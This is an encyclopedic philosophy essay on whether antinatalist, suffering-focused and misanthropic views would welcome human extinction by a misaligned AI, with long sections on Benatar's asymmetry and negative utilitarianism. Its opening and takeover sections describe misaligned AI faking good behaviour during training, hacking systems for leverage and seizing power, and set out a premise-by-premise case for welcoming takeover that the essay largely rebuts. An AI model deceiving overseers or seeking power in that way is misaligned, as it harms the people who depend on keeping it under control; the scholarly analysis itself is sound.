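# Antinatalist, suffering-focused and misanthropic views of human extinction by AI

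## Three ways to judge human extinction, and the question AI raises

Pro-extinctionism is the view that a world without humans would be better than one with them. Several positions in moral philosophy can lead to it. Antinatalists hold that bringing new people into existence is wrong, or always a harm. If everyone therefore stopped having children, the last human would die in roughly 120 years. Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that prioritise preventing suffering over creating happiness, and some of its adherents conclude that no world is better than one with nobody in it to suffer. Misanthropy, as philosophers use the word, is a moral condemnation of humanity as a whole for its conduct and character, though a misanthrope may still like many individual people. A person can hold any of these views and still want humanity to continue. Most of those who do favour extinction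 want it to happen through people choosing not to have children.

Some researchers now think advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone without any human having chosen it. Should someone who thinks the world would be better without humans welcome an AI that removes them? Some people might say yes. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a future in which more and more people want humanity destroyed, some to end what they see as endless unhappiness, others to punish genocide, oppression or harm to the environment.

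The AI in question is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would reject. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) gives a definition suited to worries about catastrophe, under which a system is misaligned if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the idea that a misaligned AI must be conscious to be a threat as a common misconception, because training can produce strategic behaviour, such as hacking into critical systems for bargaining leverage, whether or not the system is conscious.

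An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future, whether or not they kill everyone. The usual argument for expecting one is that money, technology and political influence help with almost any goal, so a system that pursues a goal has a reason to acquire them and to stop people from interfering. As *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out, a clever enough misaligned system could fake good behaviour during training and seize power later.

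### Going extinct and being extinct

Asking whether extinction would be bad raises two questions. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, distinguishes going extinct, the process by which the last humans die, from being extinct, the state of there being no humans afterwards. The distinction resembles the one between dying and being dead. Some people dread a painful death but do not mind the thought of no longer existing, while others would mind no longer existing even if dying were painless.

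Few people, even among pro-extinctionists, dispute that the process of going extinct is bad if it makes people suffer or cuts their lives short against their will. People disagree about how to judge the state that comes after.

On an equivalence view, extinction is only as bad as the process of going extinct. Nothing more goes wrong once the last person has died, because nobody is left for it to be bad for. The philosopher Jan Narveson, for example, saw nothing bad in everyone freely deciding not to have children, even if the species ended as a result, and he concluded that people have no duty to keep humanity going.

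Further-loss views also count the loss of humanity's future. In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much larger than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors of a 99% war could still have descendants. Most people think the opposite. The astronomer Carl Sagan had already estimated how many future people extinction would prevent. If humanity lasts another 10 million years, with a steady population of about five billion and lives of 100 years, the total is 500 trillion.

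Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* answers the possible objection that extinction horrifies us because of the deaths, not because trillions of future people would never exist. Billions of people will die even if humanity does not go extinct, many of them horribly and too early. The difference seems to be that others will survive them. Further-loss theorists disagree about why that should matter so much. Some count the happiness of future lives, while others think humanity has a value of its own, a position that *Why Prevent Human Extinction?* opposes.

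Pro-extinctionists think being extinct would be better for humanity than continuing to exist. David Benatar, the best-known living antinatalist, argues for this from an asymmetry between pleasure and pain, in which the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses it. Someone can think extinction would be better without thinking it would be good. Simon Knutsson, a philosopher with a suffering-focused view, regards an empty world as the best possible one but declines to call it good.

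All three camps agree that a catastrophe gets worse as more people die, but they disagree about how extinction itself affects the total badness. Equivalence theorists think it adds nothing beyond the badness of the deaths, Parfit thinks it adds a great deal, and pro-extinctionists think it reduces the total.

People who are not pro-extinctionists can agree that some worlds with people in them are worse than a world without people. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, imagines a "Hell on Earth" in which every person leads a wretched life, perhaps after a climate catastrophe or under a totalitarian world government. Extinction would relieve those people and spare anyone else from joining them, so it might be good. Finneron-Burns argues that even Johann Frick, who defends the value of humanity for its own sake, ought to accept that extinction there would not be bad, since Frick wants to preserve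 a humanity that flourishes. Pro-extinctionists think the actual world is also worse than one without people, and Benatar thinks any world with people in it would be.

### A superintelligence that kills everyone

Torres has also applied the three positions to an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. In the thought experiment, the system runs millions of times faster than a brain, so on its timescale a person reaching for the plug takes centuries. It works out physics that people cannot follow. Everyone on Earth dies within a week, for reasons nobody understands, and the system uses the atoms of their bodies for its own purposes. Torres doubts this will happen and asks only how to judge it if it did.

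Equivalence theorists think human extinction would be bad only because of the eight billion deaths and the terror that goes with them. That terror might well exceed the terror of other disasters, because people could not console one another with the thought that the world would go on. Further-loss theorists agree that the deaths and terror would be bad, but often regard them as the smaller part of the loss. Most pro-extinctionists also call the killing terrible, but they think the world would be better afterwards, without human misery or the damage humans do to other living things.

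The three views disagree if the method changes. If the superintelligence harms nobody and convinces everyone, by honest argument, that having children is wrong, humanity dies out over about 120 years. The equivalence theorist sees nothing wrong with this and most pro-extinctionists strongly approve, while the further-loss theorist still sees an immense tragedy. If the superintelligence instead kills everyone instantly, without pain or warning, equivalence theorists disagree with one another, since some follow Epicurus in thinking that death cannot harm the person who dies.

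*Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments* (Vilaça, 2026) is a reply to Torres in the *Canadian Journal of Bioethics*, which published the original article the year before. Much of the reply concerns scholarship. Torres asserts that bioethicists and philosophers have not examined the subject properly, and Vilaça points out that the article cites too little to show this. Vilaça also objects that Torres imagines a superintelligence without offering evidence about it, which may draw worry away from less dramatic and more probable threats. That is a reasonable point about where to direct concern, but it does not affect the conditional question, because how one should judge an event does not depend on how likely it is.

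Two of Vilaça's objections have more substance. Vilaça finds it unclear why these three positions should be the main ones. Torres gives no criterion, but one is easy to supply: being extinct is better than continuing to exist, worse, or neither, and each position takes one of these answers. The scheme fits people with mixed reasons less well, such as someone who thinks extinction would prevent a great deal of agony but also destroy everything worth having in art and science. Vilaça also dislikes phrases such as "the vast majority of pro-extinctionists accept", which Torres supports by citing a handful of authors. I give this objection some weight, because it matters a good deal how many pro-extinctionists would condemn the killing, and Torres has no survey of them. Vilaça does not challenge the distinction between going extinct and being extinct.

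The rest of the reply is about artificial heirs. Torres had linked an article by Vilaça and Andrea Lavazza to "digital eugenics". Vilaça answers that the two asked only what might carry on human value if extinction were already unavoidable, and never proposed replacing anyone. Successionists do propose replacing humanity with AI, which they see as a superior heir that would create more value than people would. Torres reports that this idea is widespread in the technology sector. Antinatalist, suffering-focused and misanthropic pro-extinctionists favor extinction because they expect it to reduce harm, so they would have no reason to welcome an heir that suffers or inflicts suffering as humans do.

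### From a better world to a welcome takeover

A person who accepts the pro-extinctionist judgement could reason from it to a welcome for AI takeover in these steps:

1. A world without humans is better than a world with them.
2. The way in which humans come to an end does not defeat this.
3. An AI takeover would produce such a world.
4. Nothing worse would follow.
5. So an AI takeover is welcome.

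The conclusion needs all four premises. The first is pro-extinctionism. Benatar and most others who accept the first premise reject the second, because they think killing people is impermissible even as a way to reach a better state. Someone who judges acts purely by their results could accept the second, provided the gain afterwards outweighs the horror of the dying.

Premise 3 is not true by definition, though it sounds almost as if it were. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three things that powerful AI systems could do to people. Domination is illegitimate power over what people do. Incapacitation is the loss of the means to build a decent life, such as food, shelter and social ties. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the course of civilisation. A takeover could involve all three and leave billions alive. Bales treats extinction as separate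 but related, because AI systems that care nothing for human flourishing would remove one safeguard against it, which is that the people who now make the big decisions mostly want humanity to survive. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) likewise lists extinction as one possible form of a takeover catastrophe, alongside the loss of control and the loss of the capacity to lead flourishing lives.

For a pro-extinctionist, an AI takeover with survivors could be worse than either extinction or continued human control. The misery would go on, possibly in something close to Finneron-Burns's Hell on Earth, and AI systems would decide whether people could end it by having no more children. But Bales guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably. He also argues that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful, and that the case for this is still speculative.

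Unlike an asteroid, a misaligned AI that killed everyone would still be there afterwards, pursuing its goals with the resources of a planet or more. This is why premise 4 includes s-risks. An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of what Ajantaival (2025), in *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, calls "vastly more suffering than Earth so far". Ajantaival repeats a comparison in which preventing extinction, and doing nothing else, is like buying more tickets in a lottery that has s-risks among its outcomes. But an AI that outlived humanity could also cause suffering on that scale, so the comparison is a weaker argument for letting AI wipe out humanity than it may seem.

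Such suffering could arise without malice. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, points to factory farming. People killed at least 10 billion land animals for meat in 1970 and about 70 billion in 2020. A future civilisation might exploit enormous numbers of minds for computation, or run detailed simulations of evolution, without caring what the creatures inside went through. An AI might also cause suffering deliberately, out of something like vengefulness or because the suffering served another goal. DiGiovanni thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than human extinction, but this is only partly reassuring if scale matters. If a takeover carried a one in a hundred chance of a future with a thousand times the suffering that a human future would contain on average, the expected suffering from that chance alone would be ten times what the takeover prevented.

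Many of the beings at risk would be digital minds, computer systems that may have experiences, including suffering. If no computer can feel anything, a large part of the worry behind premise 4 disappears. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 experts from early 2025. Their median estimates were a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle, a 20% chance that someone will have created one by 2030, and a 65% chance by 2100. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that the sample probably contains too many people who already took the idea seriously. The experts disagreed about whether the lives of these minds would be good or bad on balance, but leaned slightly towards good. Those who expected bad lives mentioned mistreatment, suffering during training, and designers who neglect welfare. However, the experts mostly had in mind minds built by companies, which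 have to answer to customers and regulators, unlike a misaligned AI that had taken over.

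## The antinatalist case that it is better never to be born

Benatar, a philosopher at the University of Cape Town, made his case for antinatalism in his 2006 book *Better Never to Have Been*. He argues that coming into existence is always a serious harm to the person created. He uses an asymmetry between pleasure and pain to argue that there is always a harm, and a separate argument about the quality of human lives to argue that it is large. Harman (2009), in *Critical Study*, points out how radical this is. Someone could agree that parents harm their children by creating them but think they also benefit them greatly, so that having children is usually fine. Benatar denies that the benefits can make up for the harm.

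### The asymmetry

Benatar compares a scenario in which some person, X, exists with one in which X never exists.

| | X exists | X never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present: bad | Absent: good, even though nobody enjoys the absence |
| Pleasure | Present: good | Absent: not bad, because the absence deprives nobody |

In *Every Conceivable Harm*, his 2012 reply to critics, Benatar explains that the entries in the right-hand column are comparisons. The absence of pain is "good" in the sense that it is better than the pain X would have had, and the absence of pleasure is "not bad" in the sense that it is no worse than the pleasure X would have had. He thinks that an experience nobody has is, taken alone, neither good nor bad.

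The philosopher David Boonin imagined a Lucky Child, who will have 1 million units of pleasure and only 100 units of pain. Most people would say that the parents of such a child do nothing wrong. Benatar disagrees, for the reasons set out in the table. Existing brings the child 100 units of pain and never existing brings none, so never existing is better in terms of pain. Existing also brings a million units of pleasure, but if the child never exists, nobody goes without them, so never existing is no worse in terms of pleasure. Never existing therefore has the only advantage, and this would still be true with a billion units of pleasure. Benatar accepts in the book that even a life of utter bliss, spoiled by a single pinprick, is worse than no life at all. The only exception is a life with nothing bad in it, which he calls "neither a harm nor a benefit", in a phrase quoted by the philosopher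 Campbell Brown.

Benatar rejects assigning zero to never existing when comparing it with the life of the Lucky Child, which has 999,900 more units of pleasure than pain. Scoring the pleasure as a million and its absence as zero already assumes that the pleasure is an advantage over its absence, which is the point in dispute. He gives the example of Sick, who often falls ill but recovers quickly, and Healthy, who never falls ill and lacks the capacity for quick recovery. The capacity is good for Sick, but it does not make Sick better off than Healthy, who has no use for it.

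### Four everyday judgments

Benatar calls the asymmetry a fundamental moral truth and suspects that most people accept it until they see where it leads. His main reason for keeping it is that it explains four other judgments, which he takes to be common:

- People have a duty not to create children who would lead miserable lives, but no duty to create children who would lead happy ones.
- It is strange to have a child for that child's own sake, but not strange to avoid having a child because the child would suffer.
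- Parents can regret, for the sake of a suffering child, that they had the child. Nobody can regret, for the sake of a happy child who never existed, having failed to create one.
- People are rightly sad about strangers who suffer far away, but need not mourn the happy people who are missing from an uninhabited island.

If the absence of pleasure were bad even when nobody was deprived of it, we would have reason to mourn an empty island, and a couple who could have had a happy child but didn't would have let that child down.

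David Spurrett doubts that these judgments are as common as Benatar supposes. Many religious people believe in a duty to have children, and many parents say they want a child for the child's sake. Benatar answers the first point well by arguing that people who have children because God commands it, or because the nation needs them, are not acting for the benefit of the child. His reply about parents is weaker. He dismisses what they say as the view of people who have not thought much about the matter, but he had offered the strangeness of such talk as evidence, so he should also count the people who do not find it strange.

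Other critics accept some of the judgments but explain them differently. Thaddeus Metz proposes a single rule, that people may create a life if and only if it would be worth continuing. Benatar answers that this merely restates the judgment about duties and leaves the empty island unexplained. Rivka Weinberg thinks people have obligations only to those who do or will exist. Creating a miserable child sets back somebody's interests, but failing to create a happy child does not. Benatar objects that Weinberg considers only what happens when people breach these supposed duties. When people keep them, creating the happy child leaves somebody who benefits, but refusing to create the miserable child does not. Weinberg therefore needs a reason to consider only the breaches, and Benatar thinks his asymmetry provides it.

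Boonin gives a more elaborate explanation, in which he treats absent pain and absent pleasure alike and adds that it is normally wrong to choose an option that makes things worse for somebody who will actually exist. Benatar again replies that one could as easily say it is wrong to pass up an option that makes things better for somebody who will actually exist. He also notes that a principle about wrong choices cannot explain judgments about sadness and regret.

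His demand for a deeper reason is fair, but his own asymmetry also lacks one, since it treats the difference between pain and pleasure as basic. A critic could start from a milder difference, on which preventing harm matters more than giving benefits. Benatar replies that human lives contain so much harm that this view would lead to antinatalism anyway. That depends on how much more harm matters. If a unit of pain counts for *n* units of pleasure, the Lucky Child's life is worth starting whenever *n* is below 10,000. The milder view does not fit all four judgments exactly, because it leaves some reason to create happy people. But it comes close, and it does not imply that a single pinprick makes a blissful life not worth starting.

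### Does the table treat pain and pleasure consistently?

In the right-hand column, nobody exists to enjoy the absence of pain or to miss the pleasure. Benatar nevertheless counts the absence of pain as an improvement but refuses to count the absence of pleasure as a loss. If he judges the absence of pain by the interests X would have had, it seems he should judge the absence of pleasure the same way, and then that absence is worse for X. If he ignores the missing pleasure because X does not exist, he should ignore the missing pain too.

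Metz raises a similar objection when he asks why a person who never exists is not worse off than that person could have been. Benatar answers that the pleasures would have been good for that person if that person had existed, but that their absence is not worse if the person never exists. This is a fair reply to Metz, who had accepted the asymmetry for the sake of argument at that point. But it gives a reader who doubts the asymmetry no reason to accept it, and for that reader the case depends entirely on the four judgments.

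Skott Brill objects to the example of Sick and Healthy. He argues that quick recovery is good only as a means, so it is worthless to somebody who never falls ill, whereas pleasure is good in itself, and the absence of something good in itself is always worse than its presence. Benatar replies that "pleasure is good in itself" could mean either that it is good for beings who exist to have pleasure, or that it is good for there to be beings who have it. Only the second meaning helps Brill. Benatar argues against it by imagining "shmersons", creatures who would get great pleasure from putting their fingers in their ears. He finds it bizarre to say that the world is worse for not containing any. But further-loss theorists who value the future for the happiness in it have to say something close to that, and many of them would readily do so.

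Brown argues that Benatar's view ranks some cases implausibly. Benatar is indifferent between never existing and a long life of pure joy, so he should also be indifferent between never existing and a painless life with one faint moment of pleasure. Yet the first life is plainly better than the second for the person living it. Benatar can say that pleasure counts when comparing two lives but not when comparing a life with never existing. But then he cannot rank all the possibilities on a single scale from worst to best, which is a considerable weakness in a theory about which outcomes are better.

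### Are lives worse than people think?

The asymmetry alone does not show how bad it is to come into existence. The pinprick life would be a harm, but hardly one worth ending humanity over. Benatar's quality-of-life argument is meant to show that actual lives are very bad, whatever the people who live them report. He names three reasons to distrust the reports:

- Optimism bias: people recall good experiences more readily than bad ones, and expect the future to go better than it does.
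- Adaptation: after a misfortune, such as losing the use of their legs, people rate their lives lower for a while, and then their ratings climb back towards the old level even if nothing has improved.
- Comparison: people judge their lives against other people's, so they overlook the bad things that happen to everybody, such as ageing and death.

Brooke Alan Trisel objects that psychologists have mostly studied undergraduates, many of them American, and that some research on Japanese subjects casts doubt on whether the optimism bias is universal. Benatar cites a review by Margaret Matlin and David Stang that covered children and mill-workers as well as students and found that the share of experiences people called pleasant was remarkably constant, with one exception. He adds that the Japanese studies looked only at expectations about the future, not at memory or present satisfaction.

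Trisel cites a World Health Organization study in which 22% of primary care patients had persistent pain in the previous year, and points to the 78% who did not. Benatar replies that the risk over a whole lifetime is much higher than the risk in one year, and cites an estimate that more than 116 million Americans have pain that lasts for weeks to years. In Farsight's interview *The Case for Anti-Natalism*, he observes that there is chronic pain but no chronic pleasure. He also doubts that most people would accept an hour of the worst pain imaginable in return for 23 hours of the most sublime pleasure. If he is right, people give an hour of extreme pain more than 23 times the weight of an hour of extreme pleasure, but a larger amount of pleasure might still be enough.

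Saul Smilansky trusts self-reports more than Benatar does. Most people say they are happy, and the countries where people report more happiness are mostly the ones where an outsider would expect it. Benatar answers that people everywhere could overrate their lives by a similar amount, so reports would still be higher in better places but all of them would be too high. The pattern does not exclude this. But the biases show only that the reports are probably too high, and Benatar's argument requires them to be so inflated that lives people call good are in fact seriously bad. None of the studies he cites measures an error of that size.

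Adaptation is ambiguous evidence for Benatar's claim that people overrate their lives. Someone who rates their life more highly after coming to terms with a disability may be mistaken about how it is going, or may really suffer less than before. If how a life feels is a large part of how good it is, suffering less makes the higher rating partly correct. Benatar accepts that thinking one's life is good can make it somewhat better, but he insists that a gap remains between how good it seems and how good it is.

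Benatar measures that gap against a standard of perfection. He says people value health, understanding and long life but get very little of any of them compared with the best one can imagine. Trisel thinks it unfair to judge lives by conditions that the laws of nature rule out. Benatar compares his standard to a marking scheme in which a teacher marks out of 100 but sets the pass mark well below that. The comparison is a good one, but it leaves open where to set the pass mark for starting a life, which is where the disagreement lies. Benatar suggests that starting a life is harmless only if the life is perfect, which again follows from his asymmetry. Readers who reject the asymmetry may agree that human lives score poorly and still think most of them pass.

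Smilansky also thinks it telling that so few people kill themselves, and suggests that those whose lives turn out badly can end them. Benatar replies that evolution has given people a strong attachment to life, that suicide is agonising to contemplate and hurts those left behind, and that it is callous to create people on the ground that they can always kill themselves.

The part of the argument that holds up best does not depend on how good the average life is. Any child may end up with a terrible disease, or suffer assault or years of severe pain, and Benatar compares having children to Russian roulette with the gun aimed at the children. Smilansky points out that people accept large risks all the time. Benatar answers that they accept those risks for themselves, whereas parents impose the risk on somebody else. This is close to the consent-based argument. As Magnusson (2026) sets it out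 in *On the Consent-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism*, parents impose serious and lasting harm on children who have not agreed to it, and cannot justify this by saying they are saving the children from something worse. Some philosophers reject the principle behind the argument. Even people who are optimistic about human lives can take the worry about imposing such risks seriously, though most parents would say that a small risk of disaster is worth taking for a large chance of a good life.

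### Häyry's argument from upbringing

Not all antinatalists rely on Benatar. *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption* (2024), by Matti Häyry, a philosopher at Aalto University in Finland, and Amanda Sukenick, who runs a podcast on antinatalism, calls his asymmetry "incomprehensible" and his argument from the poor quality of life "unconvincing". Häyry and Sukenick argue that suffering might be tolerable if life had a purpose, but that the universe supplies none. In their view, having children gives people a sense of purpose only because adults impose a way of life centred on reproduction on them in childhood, before they can form their own ideas of happiness. Parents who do this, they say, manipulate their children and so corrupt themselves morally.

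This argument avoids the puzzles about comparing existence with non-existence, since the wrong lies in how parents treat children who exist. But all upbringing shapes children before they can consent to it. Parents who brought up a child to question whether to have children would seem to escape the charge, unless no life can have meaning without the manipulation. Häyry and Sukenick offer the argument to people whose temperament and outlook resemble their own, and do not claim that everyone must accept its premises.

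### Ending by having no more children

Benatar's *Better Never to Have Been* makes four main claims, according to its abstract on the University of Cape Town's website: coming into existence is always a serious harm, procreation is always wrong, it is wrong not to abort foetuses in the earlier stages of pregnancy, and it would be better if people stopped having children and humanity became extinct as a result. If each new life is a serious harm, every further generation adds more harm, so Benatar thinks an earlier extinction is better than a later one. He wants humanity to die out, not to be killed off, because people who already exist have an interest in living on, and a life that was not worth starting may be well worth continuing. He also rejects coercion, and in the Farsight interview he favours phasing humanity out slowly while respecting the rights of living people.

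The interviewer asks whether technology might one day remove pain and so justify having children. Benatar replies that someone in ancient times could have correctly predicted anaesthesia, which dates from the 19th century. But the prediction would not, he says, have justified creating hundreds of generations of children who had teeth pulled and limbs amputated without it.

Stopping all births at once would be hard on the last people alive. As they aged, nobody younger would be left to grow food, keep the power on or nurse them, and they would know that nothing they cared about would outlast them. Benatar's answer in the book is "phased extinction", in which people might justifiably have some children to ease the burden on the last generation.

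On Benatar's own view, gradual extinction has to meet a demanding condition to reduce harm. Suppose a generation numbers two billion and each later generation is half the size of the one before. After ten halvings, about two million people are in the last generation instead of two billion. But almost two billion others have been born in the meantime, and Benatar holds that coming into existence seriously harmed each of them. The plan spares about as many people from being in the last generation as it creates, so it reduces harm only if being in the last generation is worse than the whole harm of an ordinary life. A steeper decline creates fewer people but leaves each generation with less help in old age.

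In the interview Benatar sounds less willing to accept new births as a way to ease the suffering of the last people. He expects that suffering to be considerable but denies that it is an argument for having children, which he compares to a Ponzi scheme that needs ever more sufferers to relieve the existing ones. The two positions are consistent if he objects to endless reproduction, because a phased decline eventually stops. The comparison still applies to some extent to a phased decline, which also creates people for the sake of those already here.

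Quillette's *The Anti-Natalist Paradox* (2018) criticises the book for treating the final population as a single block, when people differ enormously in their access to the essentials of life. This matters for any plan that relies on a gentle decline, because the rich could pay for the labour of the few remaining young people while the poor would suffer most. Benatar could agree and call for a fairer decline, but somebody would have to organise it worldwide, without coercion, for several generations.

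### Creating artificial minds

Benatar extends his view to all sentient beings, and his asymmetry would apply to a digital mind that could feel pain as it does to a child. If creating a being that can suffer harms it, an engineer who makes a sentient AI does wrong for the same reason a parent does. Giving the AI good working conditions would not excuse the engineer, just as a million units of pleasure did not excuse the parents of the Lucky Child.

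Engineers, unlike parents, might be able to create a mind that has pleasures but no pain, frustration or other harm. Its existence would be "neither a harm nor a benefit", and Benatar's asymmetry would give no reason against creating it. But a system that wanted things and sometimes failed to get them might already have a bad life in Benatar's sense, and nobody yet knows how to check whether it does.

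The quality-of-life argument applies less well to digital minds, because the evidence for it comes from human psychology. A digital mind might overrate its life, underrate it, or have no settled opinion. Benatar's distrust of self-reports carries over easily, though, since companies train AI systems to talk in particular ways. He imagines someone genetically engineering slaves to be happy with slavery despite great hardship, and asks whether it would be acceptable to breed more of them. He argues from this case that contentment does not settle whether a life is good. The argument applies just as well to a sentient AI whose makers have trained it to say that it enjoys its work.

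Lang defends "anti-AI-natalism", the view that creating sentient AI is impermissible because of the risks to the AI itself. Lang starts from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin's antinatalist argument but thinks it fails for children, because parents can reasonably expect a child to endorse, without delusion, having been created. Lang thinks the makers of a sentient AI cannot reasonably expect this. Benatar would disagree about children, since he thinks people who are glad to be alive are usually under an illusion. For people who trust human self-reports more than Benatar does, Lang's argument gives a reason for caution about sentient AI that doesn't count against having children. The argument would weaken if researchers learned to predict what a new mind would think of its own existence, but Benatar's objection would still apply to any mind that could suffer at all.

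The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has imagined a superhuman artificial ethicist that becomes antinatalist. Gloor's *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment* responds to this scenario. Most misaligned systems would not be antinatalist. An AI that ended human births and then ran billions of programs that could suffer would, in Benatar's terms, be doing what parents do, on a larger scale. A takeover would bring about the world Benatar prefers only if the AI could not suffer, created nothing that could, and left no other sentient life to reproduce.

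## Negative utilitarianism and the argument that it favours destroying the world

Benatar can condemn killing because he thinks people who already exist have an interest in continuing to live. Negative utilitarianism, the utilitarian form of suffering-focused ethics, has no obvious place for that interest. It holds that the best outcome is the one with the least suffering, and that happiness counts for much less or for nothing. If killing everyone would lead to less suffering than letting people live, a negative utilitarian seems committed to saying that the killing is right. Many philosophers have thought this is enough reason to reject the theory.

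Suffering-focused ethics is broader than negative utilitarianism. In their general introduction to it, Knutsson and Vinding describe several types of view, which usually concern severe suffering more than discomfort. Someone can hold such a view and also think that killing people is wrong.

### Popper's advice to governments

Negative utilitarianism grew out of remarks by the philosopher Karl Popper in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. Popper thought that human suffering makes a direct appeal for help, and that there is no similar call to make someone happier who is already doing well. He also denied that pleasure can outweigh pain, especially someone else's pain. He proposed "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all" in place of the greatest happiness for the greatest number.

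Popper's other reasons were political, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. He thought people agree about misery more easily than about happiness, so a government can find support for reducing poverty, unemployment, war and disease. In his view, leaders who pursue perfect happiness end up imposing their own idea of it on others, and are tempted to excuse one generation's misery as a means to a later generation's happiness.

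Popper could hold all this without a view on whether an empty world would be better than ours. He also listed minimising suffering alongside two other aims, tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. When a critic objected that minimising suffering would require destroying humanity, Popper replied that this would probably follow if this aim were the test of right action, but that he had meant it only as a rule of thumb for public policy. Ord (2013), in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, concludes from this reply that Popper was not a negative utilitarian. The objection therefore applies to a theory that others built from his remarks.

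### Four versions and one formula

Toby Ord is a philosopher sympathetic to classical utilitarianism, on which happiness and suffering count equally. He distinguishes four versions of the negative theory, and most of the differences between them fit into one formula:

value = happiness − *k* × suffering

Here *k* is the trade ratio, the number of units of happiness a person thinks are needed to outweigh one unit of suffering. For a classical utilitarian *k* is 1. The negative versions are:

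- Weak: happiness and suffering both count, but suffering counts more. *k* is a finite number above 1, and may be very large.
- Lexical-threshold: some amount of suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can outweigh it. A finite *k* may work below the threshold, but none works above it.
- Lexical: no amount of happiness can outweigh any suffering, however slight, though happiness still breaks ties. No finite *k* gives this result.
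- Absolute: only suffering counts. Again no finite *k* will do, because happiness drops out of the formula and leaves value = −suffering.

In a village of ten people, nine have 20 units of happiness and 1 unit of suffering each. The tenth has a painful illness, with 21 units of suffering and no happiness. The village has 180 units of happiness and 30 of suffering in total. An empty world scores zero. The table gives each version's verdict on this village and on the same village if the tenth person had never existed, which leaves 180 units of happiness and 9 of suffering. The verdicts for the lexical-threshold version assume a threshold of 20 units of suffering in one life and a *k* of 10 below that.

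| Version | Village of ten | Village without the tenth person |
|---|---|---|
| Classical (*k* = 1) | +150, better than empty | +171, better than empty |
| Weak (*k* = 10) | −120, worse than empty | +90, better than empty |
| Lexical-threshold | Worse than empty | +90, better than empty |
| Lexical | Worse than empty | Worse than empty |
| Absolute | Worse than empty | Worse than empty |

A weak negative utilitarian with a *k* below 6 would agree with the classical utilitarian about the full village, since 180 divided by 30 is 6. The weak and lexical-threshold versions give the same results in the table but would differ if the village grew. With *k* at 10, each extra villager like the first nine adds 10 points, so thirteen more would make the village better than nothing, whereas no number would on the lexical-threshold version. If the villagers lost all their happiness and kept their pains,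 the village would become worse on the lexical version, but its value would not change on the absolute one.

Ord objects to absolute negative utilitarianism because it gives happiness no weight. He imagines a utopia, free of suffering, that is about to lose all but its mildest pleasures, piped music and potatoes. An absolute negative utilitarian would not care whether this happened. A lexical one would care, but would still impose the same bleak life on everyone to stop one inhabitant from pricking a thumb on a thorn.

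Lexical-threshold views avoid the thorn objection, and Ord's argument against them is more intricate. It uses a series of pains from a pinprick up to extreme agony, each barely distinguishable from its neighbours. Unless some step in the series makes the pain infinitely worse, agony is only finitely many times worse than a pinprick. If each of 1,000 steps made the pain 1% worse, for instance, agony would be about 21,000 times as bad. Some amount of happiness outweighs a pinprick, so a much larger amount should outweigh the agony. Ord argues that a believer in thresholds can resist this only by accepting an infinite jump somewhere in the series or a limit on how much value happiness can add.

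The second way out is more attractive than Ord allows. In a passage quoted in the online essay *Against Negative Utilitarianism*, Knutsson suggests that each further amount of happiness may add less value than the one before. If the total value of happiness can never rise above some ceiling, no amount of happiness can compensate for suffering whose badness exceeds that ceiling, and there is no sudden jump anywhere along the scale of pain. The drawback is that a new happy life then matters less if many happy people already exist, even in places nobody here will ever reach.

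Weak versions need a common scale for happiness and suffering to make sense of a claim such as "suffering counts ten times as much", and there is no natural one. Ord thinks the only workable scale is how much each contributes to a person's own wellbeing. But then a negative utilitarian must sometimes oppose what is good for everybody. Suppose that everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness, for example by training hard for a sport. If suffering counts ten times as much, each such trade scores 10 − 50 = −40, and the right act is to prevent it. This is a serious problem for the formula, but less of one for someone who, like Popper, mainly objects to trading one person's pain for another's pleasure. However, someone who lets people make their own trades no longer adds up all suffering in the same way.

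Ord has no objection to classical utilitarians who keep *k* at 1 but focus on relieving suffering because that often does the most good. He thinks this explains much of the appeal of the negative theory.

### The benevolent world-exploder

The philosopher R. N. Smart made the best-known objection in his 1958 paper *Negative Utilitarianism*. He imagines a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. If the ruler does nothing, the people now alive will certainly suffer somewhat before they die. Using the weapon would prevent that suffering, so negative utilitarianism implies that the ruler has a duty to use it, although we would surely call the act wicked. A utilitarian who counts happiness can object that many of the lives destroyed would have been enjoyable.

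Smart applies the same reasoning to single murders. A painless killing would benefit the victim, and even a painful one might, since the toothache and illness he would otherwise suffer usually far outweigh the brief pain of being stabbed. The grief of the bereaved and public fear of murder count against killing, but a state could limit both by issuing licences. Ord adds that, other things being equal, a negative utilitarian should welcome the death of his own mother.

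Smart saw that Popper's principles of tolerance and resistance to tyranny might restrain the ruler, but he thought they would ultimately fail to. He argued that tyranny is bad largely because it causes misery in the long run, and there is no long run after the weapon goes off. His brother J. J. C. Smart, also a philosopher, later wrote a chapter with the same title, *Negative utilitarianism*, in which he thought a charitable reader should not take Popper to be a negative utilitarian in his brother's sense.

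In the formula, destroying humanity scores zero, and sparing it scores future happiness minus *k* times future suffering. On the absolute and lexical versions, the ruler must use the weapon if anyone would otherwise suffer at all, and on a lexical-threshold view, if anyone would otherwise suffer past the threshold. On a weak view, the ruler must use it if *k* is larger than the ratio of future happiness to future suffering. A classical utilitarian ruler sets *k* at 1, and so should use the weapon if the future holds more suffering than happiness. Smart's case is therefore most damaging to the absolute and lexical versions, which require destruction however much happiness the future would hold.

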